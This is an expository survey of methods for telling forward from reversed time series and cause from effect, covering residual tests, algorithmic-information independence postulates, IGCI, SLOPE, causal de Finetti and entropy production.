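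Normal noise is less of an obstacle with several series than these theorems suggest. A set of series with normal noise always has a suitable model in reverse, but it need not be time-reversible. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026) measures direction by comparing two covariances, which requires at least two series. The first is between one series and the previous value of another, and the second switches the roles of the two series. In the earlier example, where Y(t) is half the sum of X(t−1) and Y(t−1) plus a shock, the covariance of Y with the previous X is ½, and the covariance of X with the previous Y is 0. Reversing the series swaps these two numbers, so the forward and backward versions differ even though both pass the residual test.

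Bhandari tests for a difference by reversing randomly chosen stretches of the recording many times. If the process is time-reversible, each altered recording is as likely as the original, so an unusually large asymmetry in the original is evidence of a direction. Some common tools do not test for this. A Granger causality test, for example, checks whether one series' past helps to predict another. In simulations of an exactly reversible system, it gave a positive result every time. Those results were correct, because one series' past did help to predict the other, but analysts often take such results as evidence of a direction.

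How often a system is recorded also affects whether its direction can be detected. Daily readings can't distinguish an hour-long cycle from a much slower one, so a fast system may appear to have no direction. The recording process can also create an apparent direction. A shock during the London afternoon appears in Tokyo's closing prices a calendar day later because of the time difference, so London seems to lead even if neither market affects the other.

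### Whether people can see the difference

Meding, Janzing and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving the arrow of time in autoregressive motion*, tested whether people notice the same asymmetry. Participants watched a white dot jump from side to side. Its position was a weighted sum of its last four positions plus noise, and half the task was to recognise reversed sequences. Participants did not know this, because the researchers had told them they were separating harmless bacteria from dangerous ones by the way they moved.

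The researchers controlled the noise by raising the size of a normal random number to a power r and keeping its sign. When r = 1, the noise is normal and it is impossible to tell which way the series runs. When r is above 1, most noise values are small and a few are very large. When r is below 1, the values form two clusters, with few near zero.

Ten participants took part in the main experiment, after seven others had failed a screening round with easy sequences. The ten could tell the two kinds of motion apart reliably when r was below about 0.67 or above about 1.62:

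| Observer | Threshold with r below 1 | Threshold with r above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| Residual test | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Ideal observer that knows the exact model | 0.87 | 1.18 |

Thresholds closer to 1 mean greater sensitivity. The participants performed about as well as the residual test, except when the noise was smoothed uniform. In that case they performed at chance, while the residual test was right 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain this.

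In a second experiment, with r fixed at 0.5, four of the best participants needed about 18 positions to reach 75% accuracy, while the residual test needed about 43. Part of the gap may arise because ARMA models are hard to fit to short series.

On individual sequences, the participants' answers agreed with the residual test's no more than chance would predict. They agreed much better with a simple rule that finds the dot's furthest position from the centre and checks whether a big jump came just before or just after it. When large shocks are rare, one of them throws the dot outwards and it then drifts back, so in reverse the dot drifts outwards and jumps back. When small shocks are rare, the dot drifts outwards and jumps back when the sequence runs forwards. The rule also gave the correct direction for 60% of EEG recordings.

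The experiment shows that people can learn to tell forward from reversed motion, but not that either kind looks backwards to them, because they were learning two labels for bacteria and had no reason to think about time. The thresholds also describe only people who can do the task, since seven of the 17 participants were excluded.

### Six thousand statistics

The residual test checks for one kind of asymmetry. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025) searched for a wider range in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*. They simulated 35 systems, 15 reversible and 20 irreversible, and produced 100 series of 5,000 values from each. They calculated 6,082 statistics for every series and its reversal, and recorded the absolute difference between the two values of each statistic.

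A useful statistic should change little when a series from a reversible system is reversed, and a lot when the system is irreversible. To score each statistic, the researchers matched every series with the one from a different system for which the statistic's change under reversal was most similar. The score was the percentage of matches in which both series were reversible or both were irreversible.

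Reversal had no effect on 1,414 of the statistics, including the mean and the ordinary correlation between neighbours. Most of the others scored close to 50%. Only 127 scored above 72%, and most of these belonged to three families:

| Family | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven products of nearby values | Average of x(t) × x(t+1)³ | 85% |
| Patterns of rises and falls | Frequency of two rises in a row | 73% |
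| Forecasting errors | How normal the errors are when the forecast is the mean of the last three values | 81% |

The average of x(t) × x(t+1) is the same in both directions, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Cubing one of the values removes this symmetry. Counting rises can also tell the directions apart, because a rise becomes a fall in reverse. For example, an economy that grows slowly and contracts sharply has more pairs of consecutive rises than of consecutive falls, while its reversal has more pairs of falls. The highest scores, up to 89%, came from less familiar statistics, such as the angles between successive points on the same side of the mean.

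No single statistic worked for every system. Counting rises and falls reveals the direction of the logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1−x) at each step. Run forwards, the map rises twice in a row a third of the time but never falls twice in a row. The cubic average fails on this map because, after centring, it is zero in both directions. For an autoregressive series with uniform noise, the cubic average differs between the two directions, but counting rises and falls fails. Turning that series upside down leaves its statistics unchanged, so double rises and double falls are equally common.

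For each of the 20 irreversible systems, at least one of the 127 statistics classified 99% or more of the series correctly, but choosing the right statistic in advance requires knowing what kind of asymmetry to look for. Comparing the joint distributions of long runs could in principle detect every kind, but estimating those distributions takes far more data than most recordings contain. Zanin and Papo (2025) found a similar problem in *Algorithmic Approaches for Assessing Multiscale Irreversibility in Time Series*, where most of the 15 existing tests they compared at different time scales gave conflicting results on the same data.

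### Which end is the past

Detecting that a series is irreversible does not show which end came first. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher measure only the size of the change under reversal and discard its sign. Keeping the sign would not be enough by itself. For an autoregressive series with one lagged term, coefficient φ and a variance of 1, the average of x(t) × x(t+1)³ minus the average of x(t)³ × x(t+1) is −φ(1−φ²)κ, so its sign depends on the signs of both φ and κ. Here κ is the excess kurtosis of the series, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive for many distributions with frequent extreme values.

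If φ is ½, uniform noise gives +0.27 forwards and −0.27 backwards. Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, gives −0.68 forwards and +0.68 backwards. A positive result could therefore come from either direction. But φ and κ are the same in both directions, so an analyst who assumes this linear model can estimate them and work out which sign belongs to the forward direction. The covariances of X and Y also reveal the direction of time if the analyst knows that X drives Y. Otherwise, a backward recording looks like one in which Y drives X.

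The residual test can choose the wrong direction when its assumption fails. Suppose a machine starts with a random number between 0 and 1, then doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. A recording of this machine has exactly the same statistics as the halving game read backwards. The test would therefore find a linear model with independent noise in the wrong direction, and more data would make the wrong answer more certain. Bauer and colleagues saw it as a strength that the test stays undecided when the model is wrong, but it would not stay undecided here, because the linear model fits the reversed recording perfectly.

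Treating the more predictable direction as forwards gives the opposite answer. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher found that flexible nonlinear forecasts were consistently more accurate forwards than backwards for their irreversible systems, although simple autoregressive forecasts were sometimes more accurate backwards. The predictability rule would be right about the doubling machine but wrong about the halving game, whose past can be calculated exactly while its future depends on a coin toss. Each series is the reversal of the other, so any rule that always gives opposite answers for a recording and its reversal must be right about one of these two series and wrong about the other.

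Choosing between such rules requires an argument about which kinds of process are common. Janzing bases one on a simplified physical system that interacts with a new particle at each step. Each interaction mixes the states of the system and the particle linearly and reversibly. If the particles are independent of one another and of the system before they arrive, the system follows an autoregressive model forwards in time. After the interactions, the system and the departing particles are generally dependent unless their distributions are normal. The reversed process would therefore need incoming particles that already had exactly the right dependence. Janzing also proves that the dependence created at each step is at least as large as the divergence between the backward statistics of two neighbouring values and the nearest linear model.

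This is a good reason to trust the residual test for systems that receive new disturbances from outside. The argument relies on particles being independent before they meet the system and not after, which is an assumption about the direction of time. It also doesn't apply to the doubling machine, which receives nothing from outside and only brings forward another binary digit of the starting number with each doubling.

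## Independence of cause and mechanism

Janzing's argument involves many particles, so statistics can show whether their states vary together. But a given system has only one starting state and one law that acts on it, just as Earth has only one distribution of altitudes and one way in which altitude affects temperature. Algorithmic information theory defines independence for single objects like these. Two objects are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other.

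### Information that single objects share

The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because hardly any string of that length can be described in far fewer bits than it contains. The conditional complexity K(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input.

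Algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits that somebody saves by compressing two strings together instead of separately:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Two strings are algorithmically independent if their algorithmic mutual information is zero up to a constant. The constant is needed because the choice of programming language can change all complexities by a limited amount.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, treat high algorithmic mutual information between two objects as evidence that one influenced the other or that both have a common cause. If two people write down the same 1,000 random-looking bits, they have probably been in contact. But if the bits are the first 1,000 binary digits of π, the match is weak evidence of contact, because a short program outputs them and two people could easily have chosen them independently.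 Background knowledge matters too. Any two human genomes share a great deal of information because both are human, so to find out whether two people are related, a geneticist has to measure how much their genomes still share given a description of a typical human genome.

If two strings record many independent draws of a pair of variables, their algorithmic mutual information per draw approaches the ordinary mutual information. In other cases the two measures can differ. Suppose two machines print pages of 1,000 bits, and the same fixed list determines whether each machine prints mostly 1s or mostly 0s at each position. A page from one machine is statistically independent of a page from the other, and neither influences the other. But enough pages from the first machine reveal the list, and because the machines share this design, the list shortens the description of the second machine's pages.

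Janzing and Schölkopf also restate the causal Markov condition in these terms. Under their algorithmic Markov condition, the shortest description of all the objects in a causal graph describes each one given its direct causes:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*)

Here paⱼ* is the shortest program for the direct causes of xⱼ, and the equation holds up to a constant. The condition follows if a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs are independent of one another. Like the statistical version, the condition cannot order two objects on its own, because K(x) + K(y|x*) and K(y) + K(x|y*) are always equal up to a constant, which means both orders give equally short descriptions.

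### The independence postulate

To get a direction, Janzing and Schölkopf apply the idea to distributions. Suppose that X causes Y. Imagine a source that emits values of X with distribution P(X), and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y according to P(Y|X). If nothing connects the design of the source with the design of the machine, then

I(P(X) : P(Y|X)) = 0

up to a constant. The shortest description of the joint distribution then consists of separate descriptions of the source and the machine. Lemeire and Dirkx had already proposed this principle and shown that faithfulness follows from it. In Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills, the direct effect of 0.2 cancels the indirect one only because it equals 0.5 × 0.4, so one mechanism would contain information about the others.

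Janzing and Schölkopf's example of a mixture of two normal distributions shows how the wrong direction violates the postulate. Suppose a gardener flips a coin to decide which half of the plants get fertiliser. Heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the mean is 18 cm without fertiliser and 22 cm with it. Three numbers describe this: the midpoint between the means (20 cm), the gap between them (4 cm) and the standard deviation (1 cm).

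Now suppose instead that a plant's height determined whether it got fertiliser. The distribution of heights has two humps and takes the same three numbers to describe. The mechanism would have to be an S-shaped curve:

P(fertiliser | height y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(y−20)))

The curve has two parameters, a midpoint of 20 cm and a steepness of 4. Anyone who knows the distribution of heights can work out both, because the midpoint lies halfway between the two peaks and the steepness is the distance between them divided by the variance within each group. If the gardener used a curve centred on 21 cm, the heights within each group would no longer be normally distributed. The hypothesis that height comes first therefore depends on an unexplained match between the distribution of heights and the curve.

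An analyst can reject this hypothesis without looking at the alternative. If every candidate graph requires such a match, Janzing and Schölkopf reject them all and suspect a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a cycle. Later methods mostly use a weaker consequence of the postulate, which is that the true direction has the shorter total description:

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y))

This comparison nearly always produces an answer, even when neither direction is right.

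### Additive noise in the wrong direction

A residual test will wrongly put X first if Y causes X through a mechanism other than additive noise and the resulting distribution happens to fit an additive noise model from X to Y. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (Janzing and Steudel, 2009) shows what this coincidence would require.

In the simple case of the noisy line, the sent bit X is 1 with probability 0.3, and the line flips 20% of bits. If the received bit Y had come first, the mechanism would be two probabilities, a = P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.632 and b = P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.097. The flips are independent of X only if the odds of Y = 1 are √(b(1−b)/(a(1−a))), or 0.61, which matches the actual odds of 0.38/0.62. The mechanism would therefore determine how often its own input, Y, is 1. In the true direction, the 20% flip rate does not restrict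 how often X is 1.

For continuous variables, an additive noise model makes log p(x,y) a function of x plus a function of y − f(x). Taking second derivatives gives

(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x|y) − (1/f′(x)) ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x|y)

This holds for every x, so anyone who knows p(x|y) can choose one convenient value x₀ and calculate the curvature of log p(y) everywhere with only f′(x₀) as extra information. Integrating twice leaves two unknown constants. The slope of log p(y) at a single point determines one, and the requirement that the total probability is 1 determines the other. So p(x|y) and a few numbers determine all of p(y), however intricate it is. If p(y) takes 500 bits to describe and the extra numbers take 50, the supposed cause and the supposed mechanism share at least 450 bits.

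The saving disappears for normal distributions. Describing a normal p(y) takes only two numbers, its mean and variance, and an analyst who knows p(x|y) still needs two. This agrees with the earlier result that jointly normal variables fit an additive noise model in both directions. Janzing and Steudel conclude that the inference is more reliable when p(y) is complex.

The argument applies to true distributions, but a finite sample can create additional shared information. In continuous data, each value of y usually appears once. A table of the observed p(x|y) would list all those values and therefore determine the observed distribution of y, regardless of which variable was the cause. Janzing and Steudel avoid this problem by also proving a version for variables with m possible values, where m is a prime number. In that version, the shared information is at least K(p(y)) − 2 log₂ m bits,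 up to a constant.

### Constants and the choice of machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This constant is the theory's weakest point when the objects are simple. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, argues that it hardly matters in thermodynamics. Specifying a macrostate takes around 1,000 bits, while the entropy of a macroscopic system typically exceeds 10²³ bits, so the length of a translation program is negligible.

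The same reply does not work for the plants. Three numbers at 10 bits each take 30 bits, and a translation program could easily be longer than that. Someone could therefore reverse the comparison by choosing a machine with a short built-in instruction for a particular curve.

The theory also doesn't specify how much shared information is too much. Janzing and Schölkopf leave the threshold open, and Janzing and Steudel leave it to the researcher, comparing it to the significance level of a statistical test. But unless the analyst adds a probability model, a threshold in bits doesn't fix how often a test will wrongly reject a true hypothesis, as a significance level does.

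Another difficulty is that even a simple distribution can have infinite complexity if its probabilities must be described exactly. This happens, for example, when a coin lands heads with a probability whose digits no program can compute. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, which makes the complexity also depend on that choice.

The postulate cannot always determine the direction, even when the true distributions are known and the machine used to define description length is fixed. In the doubling machine and the halving game, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a short rule connects neighbouring values in either direction. Every distribution involved has a description of constant length, so comparing description lengths does not favour either direction.

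### Initial states and one-to-one laws

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) apply the postulate to physics in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*. They assume that I(s:M) = 0, up to a constant, if a system's initial state s is prepared without knowledge of the mechanism M that will act on it. Following Charles Bennett's proposal to treat the Kolmogorov complexity of a microstate as its entropy, they show that this entropy cannot fall in a closed system.

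Let D be a one-to-one law on a finite set of states, so that different initial states always lead to different final states D(s). The proof has four steps, each of which holds up to a constant:

1. Since s and D are independent, knowing the law does not shorten the description of the initial state: K(s) = K(s|D*).
2. Given the law, a short program can compute D(s) from s, or s from D(s), so the two are equally complex: K(s|D*) = K(D(s)|D*).
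3. Extra information never makes the shortest description longer: K(D(s)|D*) ≤ K(D(s)).
4. Therefore K(s) ≤ K(D(s)).

The paper illustrates this with particles on a grid. Suppose the grid has 100 by 100 cells and 1,200 particles fill a block of 30 by 40 cells in one corner. This state can be described by the block's two dimensions, which take about 10 bits. Describing a typical scatter of 1,200 particles over the whole grid takes about 5,300 bits. If a law turned such a scatter into the neat block, the complexity would fall by about 5,290 bits, and the proof shows that the scatter and the law would have to share at least that much information. Gases normally stay mixed because their initial states are not tuned to the laws of motion in this way.

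The theorem itself is symmetric in time. The inverse of a one-to-one law is also one-to-one, and a state independent of the law is also independent of its inverse. The proof therefore applies in both directions from s, so the states before s must also be at least as complex as s. An arrow of time appears only if the independent state is at the beginning. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf assume that it is, an assumption similar to the Past Hypothesis that the initial state had low entropy.

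The possible increase is also far smaller than the grid example suggests. Ebtekar points out that algorithmic entropy changes extremely slowly when the same one-to-one rule acts repeatedly, because the initial state, the rule and the number of repetitions are enough to compute any later state. Writing down a trillion takes about 40 bits, or roughly 50 with a marker for where the number ends. If a short rule moves the particles out of their corner, the grid may look thoroughly mixed after a trillion steps, but its complexity has risen by little more than 50 bits plus the length of the rule, so it cannot have reached 5,300.

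Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf are aware of this limit. They cite Wojciech Zurek's derivation of logarithmic growth from a simple initial state and present their theorem as a generalization to any initial state that is independent of the elapsed time. *Causality* (2016), a paper on physics and computation unrelated to Pearl's book of the same name, also gives logarithmic growth as the maximum for a deterministic machine. The limit is severe for somebody trying to tell which way a film of the grid runs, because the information that a mixed state shares with the reversed law can't exceed the description of that law, including the number of steps. All the algorithmic evidence about direction therefore amounts to at most those few dozen bits, and finding them requires discovering that an apparently random scatter has a short description.

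Ebtekar holds that substantial increases in entropy appear only when an observer has an incomplete view of the system. The observer may measure positions with limited precision, see only part of the system, or lack the computing time to find the short description. The everyday growth of entropy then depends on what the observer leaves out, and the theorem does not cover this because it concerns complete microstates.

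For open systems, the postulate also implies the original postulate about P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose that many copies of a system each interact with their own surroundings. If the list of initial states is algorithmically independent of the law and the list of surroundings together, then the distribution of initial states is independent of the conditional distribution of final states given initial states. Here the initial state is the cause X and the final state is the effect Y.

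### An effect with less entropy than its cause

A residual test cannot identify the causal direction when an invertible function connects two variables without noise, because both directions fit perfectly. *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions* (Janzing, Mooij and colleagues, 2012) describes a test for this case, called IGCI, which Mooij and colleagues later included in their benchmark. Suppose that X and Y both lie between 0 and 1 and that Y = f(X), where f increases from 0 to 1. Where f is nearly flat, it squeezes many values of X into a narrow range of Y, so p(y) is high. The inverse function is steep in those same places, so if Y is treated as the cause, its distribution appears to depend on the mechanism.

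The test takes the average of ln f′(x) over the data. If p(x) is unrelated to f, this should be close to the average for a uniform X. The average slope of f between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the result should be zero or less. A negative value indicates X → Y, and a positive value indicates Y → X, because the calculation in the other direction gives the same number with the opposite sign.

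Let X be uniform on [0, 1] and let Y = X². The slope is 2x, and the average of ln(2x) is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The negative value correctly indicates that X causes Y. Half of the Y values fall below 0.25, where the parabola is flattest. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of the inverse function √y. If Y were the cause, the entire distribution of the input could therefore be calculated from the mechanism.

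In this example the effect has less entropy than the cause, so a rule that entropy rises from cause to effect would give the wrong direction. The differential entropy of Y equals that of X plus the average of ln f′(x). X has an entropy of 0 and Y has an entropy of −0.31 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf describe a physical version, in which particles cross a line, bounce off an uneven wall and recross the line. Their positions at the first crossing contain no information about the shape of the wall, but their positions at the second crossing do and are typically less uniform. This is consistent with thermodynamics because the collision conserves the joint entropy of position and momentum, while the test uses only position.

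The test can fail if p(x) happens to match f. Suppose that Y = X² as before, but X has density 2x, so large values are more common. The average of ln(2x) is then ln 2 − ½, or about +0.19, and the test wrongly puts Y first. No analysis of the data could correct this, because a uniform cause Y and a mechanism X = √Y would produce exactly the same data.

The test fails in the same way on mechanisms that have adapted to their inputs. An engineer who wants a sensor to use its output range evenly will make its response steepest where inputs are most common. The output is then uniform, and unless the input is also uniform, the test wrongly identifies the output as the cause. Janzing, Mooij and colleagues call such adaptation, whether by design or by evolution, a fundamental limitation of their method, and they point out that faithfulness has the same weakness. This limitation makes the method hard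 to trust in biology and engineering, where many mechanisms exist because they suit their inputs.

Chance can also produce a match between p(x) and the slope of f. In one model, the slope takes an independent random value on each of many short intervals. If p(x) spreads over n intervals, the test's typical error shrinks as 1/√n. With only two intervals, there is little averaging, and the test can fail badly.

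The inferred direction also depends on the choice of reference distribution. The version above compares each variable with a uniform distribution. An alternative compares each with a normal distribution of the same variance and infers that the variable closer to normal is the cause. Suppose that X is uniform and that f bunches the values of Y into a triangular distribution centred on ½. The uniform version gives −0.19 and infers X → Y, while the normal version gives +0.15 and infers Y → X. Janzing, Mooij and colleagues consider the choice of reference to be where prior knowledge enters the method, and they call it the most delicate part.

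Noise also distorts the estimates. The analyst sorts the data by x and averages the logarithm of the slope between neighbouring points. As the sample grows, neighbouring x values get closer together, but noise keeps the y values apart, so the estimated slopes grow without limit. To compensate, the analyst can compare the estimates in the two directions, but the theory for noiseless functions no longer guarantees that the answer is correct. This may help explain why the method was so sensitive to noise in the benchmark.

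### Description lengths that a computer can find

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because it would have to determine which programs ever halt. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes that lossless compression approximates it from above. A compressed file shows that a description of a certain length exists, but a shorter one may exist. Comparing two such upper bounds could therefore give the wrong sign for the difference between the true complexities. In the extreme case of encryption, a long message and its encrypted version share almost all their information, but nobody without the key is likely to find the overlap.

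The minimum description length principle replaces all possible programs with a limited family of models. Each model's score is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data given that model. *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (Marx and Vreeken, 2017) applies this principle in the SLOPE algorithm. SLOPE fits several types of function, including linear, cubic and exponential ones, and counts the bits needed to encode the parameters and the prediction errors. When one value of x occurs with many values of y, it can add a separate local function for that value if doing so reduces the total number of bits.

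SLOPE follows the postulate less closely than its motivation suggests. It describes X and Y on their own with a uniform code, whatever their actual distributions, so it never measures the complexity of P(X). The bits needed to record X and Y to their given precision cancel when the two directions are compared. The remaining difference comes from the size of the prediction errors and the bits needed to describe the functions. With 1,000 data points, errors that are 10% smaller shorten the description by about 150 bits, while a parameter adds roughly 20 to 25 bits. The result therefore depends largely on which direction has smaller errors, as in the regression-error method of Blöbaum and colleagues.

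Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, later examined this gap between the postulate and its approximations. The postulate compares descriptions of distributions, but a practical score also includes the data. The shortest joint description of data and model would have the same length in both directions, because information is symmetric. Marx and Vreeken therefore describe the model separately, and prove that the ideal expected length is then K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) plus the joint entropy of X and Y, up to a constant. The joint entropy is the same in both directions, so only the model descriptions can distinguish cause from effect.

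This justifies an ideal score computed from the true distributions. In SLOPE, however, much of the difference in score between the two directions can come from the data part, because its limited set of functions fits better in one direction than the other. This difference in fit may be a good clue to causal direction, but the theorem does not explain why.

SLOPE has a measure of confidence. If the data came from the model for one direction, a model fixed in advance for the other direction has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of describing them in at least k fewer bits. A gain of at least 10 bits would occur less than once in 1,000 cases. But the calculation treats the worse model as the exact source of the data, so a large gain can justify rejecting that model without showing that the inferred causal direction is right.

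In the original tests on 98 Tübingen pairs, SLOPE was right on all of the 32 pairs it was most confident about and on 90% of the top 74. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* later reported accuracies of 71.5% for SLOPE and 65.1% for IGCI over the whole collection, both lower than Stienstra's figures for the same methods. Neither SLOPE nor IGCI directly measures whether a cause and its mechanism share information, and neither does Stienstra's file compressor, the most literal stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

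### Data from many environments

A statistical version of the postulate becomes testable when the data come in groups, such as records from several hospitals, which may have different mixes of patients and different diagnostic habits. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the observations. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two urns and draws balls from it, replacing each one. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because each one gives evidence about which urn was picked. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no observations has a hidden parameter, like the choice of urn, that makes the observations independent once it is known.

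Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs (X, Y). They assume that the pairs are exchangeable and that, given the X values of some pairs, the Y values of those pairs are independent of the X value of any other pair. They prove that there are then two statistically independent hidden parameters, θ for the distribution of X and ψ for the mechanism from X to Y. The independence of cause and mechanism thus becomes a property of how θ and ψ vary between groups, which researchers can test with data and without reference to programs.

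Two observations from each group, such as two patients from each hospital, are enough for the test. If symptom X causes diagnosis Y, the first patient's diagnosis Y₁ is independent of the second patient's symptom X₂, given the first patient's symptom X₁. The second patient's symptom gives information about the hospital's mix of patients, but that mix does not help predict the first patient's diagnosis once the first patient's symptom is known. The corresponding independence in the reverse direction, between X₁ and Y₂ given Y₁, generally fails.

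The asymmetry appears when many noisy lines have different senders. Suppose that half of the senders transmit a 1 20% of the time, the other half 80% of the time, and every line flips 20% of bits. If a sender transmits a 1, a 1 arrives with probability 80%, whatever other bits that sender transmits. But if a 1 arrives, the probability that the sender transmitted a 1 is 86% if another bit received on the same line is also 1, and 72% if it is 0, because the other bit is evidence about the sender. The direction can therefore be recovered when the bits are grouped by line. If they are pooled, X and Y each equal 1 with probability one half, which is the case where Garrabrant's xor argument gives contradictory orders.

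Guo and colleagues simulated a similar system in which both the sender's rate and the flip rate varied between groups. They took two pairs from each group and chose the hypothesis whose independence test had the highest p-value. Over 100 repetitions at each size, accuracy converged to 100% as the number of groups increased from 100 to 4,000. Larger graphs need far more data, so the team used 10,000 groups for three variables and 100,000 for four. They regard the large number of groups as a practical weakness.

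The group labels add information that the pooled observational distribution lacks, although they include no dates and require no experiment. The method also relies on the mix of causes and the mechanism varying independently. If hospitals with sicker patients employ more experienced doctors, another patient's symptom may help to predict a diagnosis even when the patient's own symptom is known, and the correct direction would then fail the test. Hidden common causes can also make the method fail. If the groups do not differ at all, the data are independent draws from one distribution and the direction is again unidentifiable.

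Later work builds on the theorem more than it relaxes these conditions. In *Do Finetti*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) jointly estimate the causal graph and the size of causal effects using data from many environments. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to finding hidden variables behind the recorded ones.

The 2025 paper on exchangeability examines whether the idea can help with a single table of two variables. It classifies 74.4% of the Tübingen datasets as exchangeable, because they probably involve hidden variables of unknown distribution. The independence test cannot be run on a single dataset, however, because each dataset is one group. The researchers instead simulated many datasets, each with a new mechanism and new hidden distributions, and trained a neural network on them to recognise the cause.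 The network averaged 67.0% on the Tübingen pairs, close to IGCI and below SLOPE. They present this as evidence that the simulations are realistic, but it is weaker than it seems because they had weighted the simulated datasets so that nine existing methods scored about as well on them as on the Tübingen pairs, and had chosen a setting of that procedure to improve the network's results.

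## How much a trajectory reveals through entropy production

For a small system in contact with a heat bath, such as a protein in water, the divergence between a film and its reversal is also a physical quantity. Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of such systems, gives the relation path by path:

entropy produced = ln (P[path] / P[reversed path])

Here P[path] is the probability that the system follows a given sequence of states, and entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant, k. The relation follows from the rates of the individual jumps. At temperature T, a jump that releases heat q into the bath happens at e^(q/kT) times the rate of the reverse jump, and q/kT is the bath's entropy gain. Multiplying these ratios along the path adds the gains in the exponent, and the probabilities of the first and last states account for the system's own change in entropy.

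The log-ratio averaged over all paths is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forward and reversed statistics. Average entropy production is therefore the average evidence a trajectory provides about whether it is running forward or in reverse. Seifert (2025), in *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories*, warns that this equality holds for states without memory, where the next jump depends only on the current state, but not in general. Altaner and Vollmer (2012), in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics*, derive the same expressions for a class of deterministic models, in which the entropy produced is information the observer loses to unobserved details.

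### A ring of three states

Suppose a particle on a ring of three states steps clockwise with probability 0.7 and anticlockwise with probability 0.3. In a film of the particle, each clockwise step adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats of evidence that the film runs forwards, and each anticlockwise step subtracts the same amount. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 nats per step. Odds of 99 to 1 require ln 99 = 4.6 nats, which takes about 14 steps on average.

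Roldán, Neri and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Making in the Arrow of Time*, apply the fastest reliable procedure, which is to add up evidence until it reaches a threshold. On the ring, the viewer stops when steps in one direction outnumber steps in the other by six, which gives odds of 161 to 1 (a lead of five gives only 69 to 1) and takes about 15 steps. In general, the average decision time is inversely proportional to the rate of entropy production. Wrong decisions take as long as right ones, so a quick decision is as trustworthy as a slow one.

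As with the three-position wheel described earlier, these odds assume that the viewer knows which way the ring tends to turn.

### Work and the logistic formula

In other experiments, the experimenter changes the system's conditions. *The length of time's arrow* (Feng and Crooks, 2008) analyses measurements on an RNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, with a bead attached to each end. Moving the beads apart unfolds the hairpin, and moving them together lets it refold. Every run starts in thermal equilibrium.

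Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether a viewer sees a film of an unfolding run or a film of a refolding run played backwards. Either way, the hairpin appears to unfold. Let W be the work done on the molecule in the film as shown, and let ΔF be the difference in free energy between the final and initial equilibrium, which is the work that an infinitely slow pull would take. The derivation is shortest for a system that exchanges no heat during the run:

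1. In equilibrium, the forward run starts in a microstate of energy E₀ with probability e^(−(E₀−F₀)/kT), where F₀ is the initial free energy.
2. The reverse run starts in the film's last microstate, of energy E₁, with probability e^(−(E₁−F₁)/kT).
3. The laws of mechanics fix the rest of the path in both cases, so the ratio of the two path probabilities is e^((E₁−E₀−ΔF)/kT).
4. Without heat exchange, E₁ − E₀ = W, so the ratio is e^((W−ΔF)/kT).

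The same ratio holds if heat flows, because the bath's entropy makes up the difference. *Fluctuation Theorems of work and entropy in Hamiltonian systems* (2016) takes the last step with Bayes' rule. Since the coin gives each kind of film a prior probability of one half, the probability that the film runs forwards is

P(forwards | film) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(W−ΔF)/kT))

If the work W equals the free-energy difference ΔF, the viewer can only guess which way the film is running. An excess of 1 kT gives a 73% probability that it is running forward, and an excess of 4.6 kT gives 99%. The probability depends on no other detail of the film. A cup that falls off a table and breaks dissipates a few joules, or roughly 10²¹ kT, so the direction of a film of it is obvious.

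The mechanics in the third step works equally well in both directions. The asymmetry comes from the assumption that each run begins in equilibrium but need not end there.

*Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) reports that a 2005 experiment on an RNA hairpin confirmed the corresponding relation between the distributions of work in the two kinds of run. *Heat dissipation and fluctuations in a driven quantum dot* (2016) describes an experiment that applied the guessing game to an electronic device. The researchers repeatedly raised and lowered the dot's energy, and reversed the sign of the work in the downward runs to get the values that a backward film would show. They then counted how many of the runs with each value were forward.

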